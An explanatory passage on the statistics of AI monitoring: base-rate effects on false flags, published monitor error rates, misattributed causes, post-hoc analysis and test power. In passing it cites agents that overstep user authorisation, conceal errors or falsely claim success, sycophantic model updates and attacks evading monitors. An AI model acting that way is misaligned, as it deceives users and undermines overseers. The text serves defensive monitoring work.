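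A significance test supports only the claim that the stretch is improbable. Ranking a transcript among ordinary ones helps justify the reference model, as long as traffic has not changed since calibration. But a p-value is not evidence about the proposed cause, because the analyst can calculate it without specifying a cause.

Suppose a transcript contains 20 highs in a row. Under the coin-tossing model, the global p-value is less than one in a billion, so independent tosses are not a plausible explanation. Suppose also that one transcript in 10,000 contains a long, repetitive list, one in a million contains deception, and each produces such a run half the time. Lists then cause 100 times as many of these runs as deception does, so the probability of deception is only about 1%. A p-value of one in a trillion would not change this, because it is evidence only against coin tossing.

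*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability, meaning that several incompatible explanations fit the data equally well. Standard corrections for chance do not help with it, but an experiment might. The analyst could rewrite the list as ordinary prose with the same content and score it again. If the run disappears, the format probably caused it. The paper distinguishes non-identifiability from a mismatch between the measurement and the claim, such as concluding that a network uses a concept because a probe can read that concept from its activations.

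### How often a flag is correct

Rare conditions produce mostly false flags, even with a well-calibrated test. Suppose one transcript in a million has the condition, and the test catches 80% of these and flags 0.01% of ordinary transcripts. A billion transcripts would include 1,000 with the condition, of which the test would catch 800. It would also flag about 100,000 ordinary ones, so only 0.8% of its flags would be correct. In general,

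odds that a flag is correct = odds before the test × (share of faulty records flagged / share of ordinary records flagged)

The test multiplies the odds by 8,000, which is strong evidence, but they started at one in a million.

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a million log entries a day and two attempted intrusions, each affecting ten entries. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real if the software detected every intrusion, and 58% if it detected 70% of them. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. The false alarm rate therefore affects the share of alarms that are real far more than the detection rate does. Axelsson assumed these figures rather than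 measuring them. He doubted that any system could reach 1 in 100,000 and still catch more than half of all intrusions.

Current AI monitors have much higher false alarm rates than that. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a deployed monitor that checks risky actions by the company's coding agent before they run. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user authorised. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on records of rogue agents. The best, a language model acting as a judge, caught 95.4% of them with a false alarm rate of 5.6%. Another, StaticGuard, caught 86% with a false alarm rate of 78%. The table applies the formula to these figures.

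| Monitor | Correct flags if 1 record in 100 is faulty | If 1 in 10,000 is faulty | If 1 in a million is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example test above | 99% | 44% | 0.8% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 68% | 2% | 0.02% |
| Language-model judge in *StepShield* | 15% | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| StaticGuard | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

*StepShield* reports a more favourable figure of 60% for its judge, but this assumes that 8.1% of records are rogue, as in its test set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes 8%, based on the rate of malicious user queries, because no closer proxy was available. Even at that rate, it found no model that balanced missed cases and false alarms well enough for deployment.

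Some conditions are known to be much rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. False alarms can easily distort estimates this low, because a detector with a false alarm rate of 0.01% would flag that many messages even if there were no real cases.

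The harm from a false flag also matters. When Claude Code's monitor blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another way to proceed, so the monitor can be useful even if most of its blocks are mistakes.

### Real departures with ordinary causes

It is possible to correctly detect a change and still explain it wrongly. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that made Claude's responses worse in August and early September of that year. One sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong, so the answer to an English question might contain a Thai word. The third was a compiler bug that could remove the most probable token from consideration.

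A test for improbable tokens might correctly have given the Thai word a tiny p-value, but an analyst looking for coded messages would still have been wrong about the cause. The choice of score also matters, because the faulty server itself assigned the word a high probability. Log-probabilities recorded on that server could have looked normal, while a healthy server would have assigned the word a very low probability.

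Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Early complaints from users looked like normal variation, but their growing number and persistence prompted an investigation in late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with a routine change that day in how the company distributed requests among servers.

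In hindsight, the distribution of the routing errors across services is good evidence about their cause. They affected 16% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour, but never more than 0.18% of those on Amazon's Bedrock service, and less than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A change in the model should have affected all three services similarly. At the time, however, Anthropic found the mixture of symptoms and rates confusing. The compiler bug was even harder to diagnose because the same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. Engineers reversed the software change on Sonnet 4 even though they never reproduced the bug there.

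An ordinary cause can also lie outside the company. Anthropic built a classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration to detect conversations about making nuclear weapons. On synthetic test prompts, it caught 94.8% of the concerning ones and raised no false alarms, but on live traffic it flagged harmless conversations about events in the Middle East. A second system, which analysed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as discussions of the news.

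The test could not have ruled out such errors. Its overall accuracy was 96.2%, which implies that nearly three quarters of the prompts were concerning. If the test included 200 harmless prompts, a true false-alarm rate of 1.5% could still have produced no false alarms. Perhaps none of those prompts resembled that month's news.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

An analyst who tries every combination of several probes, window lengths and thresholds can correct for the search. It is more dangerous to look at the transcript first, see a dense patch of about 40 tokens on one probe, and then run a single test on that probe with a 40-token window. A different patch would have led to a different test, but nobody recorded the alternatives, so nobody knows how large a correction to make.

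This does not require dishonesty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites an influential neuroscience study in which research groups reached different results from the same dataset and question. Psychologists responded to similar problems with preregistration, recording their analysis plans before seeing the data.

For telemetry, the simplest remedy is to explore one set of transcripts freely, then fix the probe, layer, threshold and window and apply the rule once to fresh transcripts. Suppose an analyst notices while exploring that nine highs in a row seem especially common when an agent conceals an error. The rule flags 4% of ordinary transcripts, so if there is no connection, it should flag about two of 50 fresh transcripts with concealed errors. If it flags eight, and the transcripts are independent, the p-value is about 0.08%. This p-value needs no correction for the number of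 ideas the analyst tried while exploring.

A test on fresh records can show that a pattern recurs, but not what happened in the original transcript. To find that out, the analyst needs evidence that wasn't used to select the stretch, such as server logs or the files the agent changed.

The same separation helps when developers improve a monitor. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic examples of attacks that had got past the monitor. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, Apollo tested it on other attacks Anthropic had never had access to. The monitor caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, but this is weaker evidence because it includes the attacks Anthropic had seen.

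### What a clean result means

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a fault of a stated kind and size. Without knowing the power, an analyst can't learn much from a clean result. For example, the run test caught the long, mild fault in the earlier comparison only about 7% of the time. If the analyst initially put the probability of such a fault at 50%, a clean run test would lower it only to 49%. Segment scores chosen for this kind of fault almost always caught it, so a clean result from them would lower the probability from 50% to about 1%.

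Low power may help explain why Anthropic's evaluations missed the routing bug, which initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions and the model normally answers 80% correctly. Even if every misrouted answer were wrong, the score would fall by only 0.6 percentage points on average, about half its standard error. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect that drop about 13% of the time, provided the evaluation used the faulty routing system.

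A test result can also look like an improvement when the system has become worse. Before OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively agreeable, its offline evaluations generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI later noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so approval ratings could have risen because of the fault.

The most direct way to measure power is to plant known faults and run the whole procedure at its usual threshold. In the study of auto mode, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while the monitor blocked 89% of them. The difference is too large to be chance, though Anthropic sells the product it was testing.

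These planted commands do not establish the monitor's power against every fault. The earlier version caught 83% of 52 real overreaching actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 91%. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones. A blind check is more convincing, and the nuclear classifier had one by accident when it caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running.

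### Reading the top of the list

Some practitioners want calibrated error rates before anyone acts on a monitor's output. Others would read the highest-scoring records without calculating a p-value. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains the practical appeal of the second approach by noting that operators usually choose a threshold based on how many records staff can review, not on a target share of correct flags.

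If the transcripts are of the same length and kind, p-values and scores rank them in the same order, so both sides would read the same transcripts first. They disagree about where to stop and what to conclude. Suppose a service handles a million transcripts a day, and on average one has the fault. The example test flags about 100 a day, so reading every flagged transcript takes about as much work as reading the top 100. Either way, reviewers would see the faulty transcript about 80% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the flags would be correct, which is a good reason not to accuse the model because of a flag alone, but the flagged transcripts may still be worth reading.

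*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) shows how much the ranking score matters. The task was to find records in which an agent claimed success but had failed. Reading the 10% of records ranked highest by a simple text classifier would find 72% of these cases, and half of the records read would be false alarms. Using the best language-model judge instead would find only 13%, barely more than the 10% that random reading would find. The failures were common, at about 7% of records by these figures, so the same ranking would do far worse with a rare fault.

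Ranking still works when the reference model is wrong, provided that faulty records tend to score higher. But reviewers who read the 100 top-ranked transcripts each day will read 100 even when nothing is wrong, and only 100 when 1,000 are faulty. Ties are also a problem. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* points out that if 5% of harmless records share the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything will flag at least 5% of them. Reviewers with time for only 2% would have to choose among the ties at random.

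Reviewing the highest-scoring cases first is not always the best use of a reviewer's time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on how much harm an error could do, how much work it takes to review and whether the reviewer can act on it. In the paper's tests, this ranking performed almost the same as ranking by risk alone on one measure and better on another, but the better result depended on assumptions about which types of error reviewers could act on.

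Reviewers also make mistakes. In the auto mode study, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests for permission. Approving commands while working is different from investigating flagged transcripts, but a long list of mostly harmless records could have a similar effect. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore a system that was usually wrong, even if they had time to investigate every alarm.

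Calibration lets the operator estimate how many flags to expect on an ordinary day. If the test normally flags 100 independent transcripts, 150 flags would be five standard deviations too many. An operator who always reviews a fixed list of 100 would miss that excess. However, a new kind of task may have no calibration set, and waiting for one could delay the response to harm that is already happening. A poor calibration set is worse than none in one respect, because it gives error rates that look precise but are wrong.

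How much calibration an operator needs should depend on what happens after a flag. Reading a transcript or making an agent retry an action takes little effort, and Anthropic reasonably reversed a software change on Sonnet 4 without proof that it was causing harm. Shutting down a service automatically or announcing that a model has deceived its users requires known error rates and evidence against the rival explanations. An operator can start by ranking transcripts and calibrate later, but reviewers will then need to read a random sample as well, because the transcripts they have already read came from the top of the list and will not serve as the calibration set.
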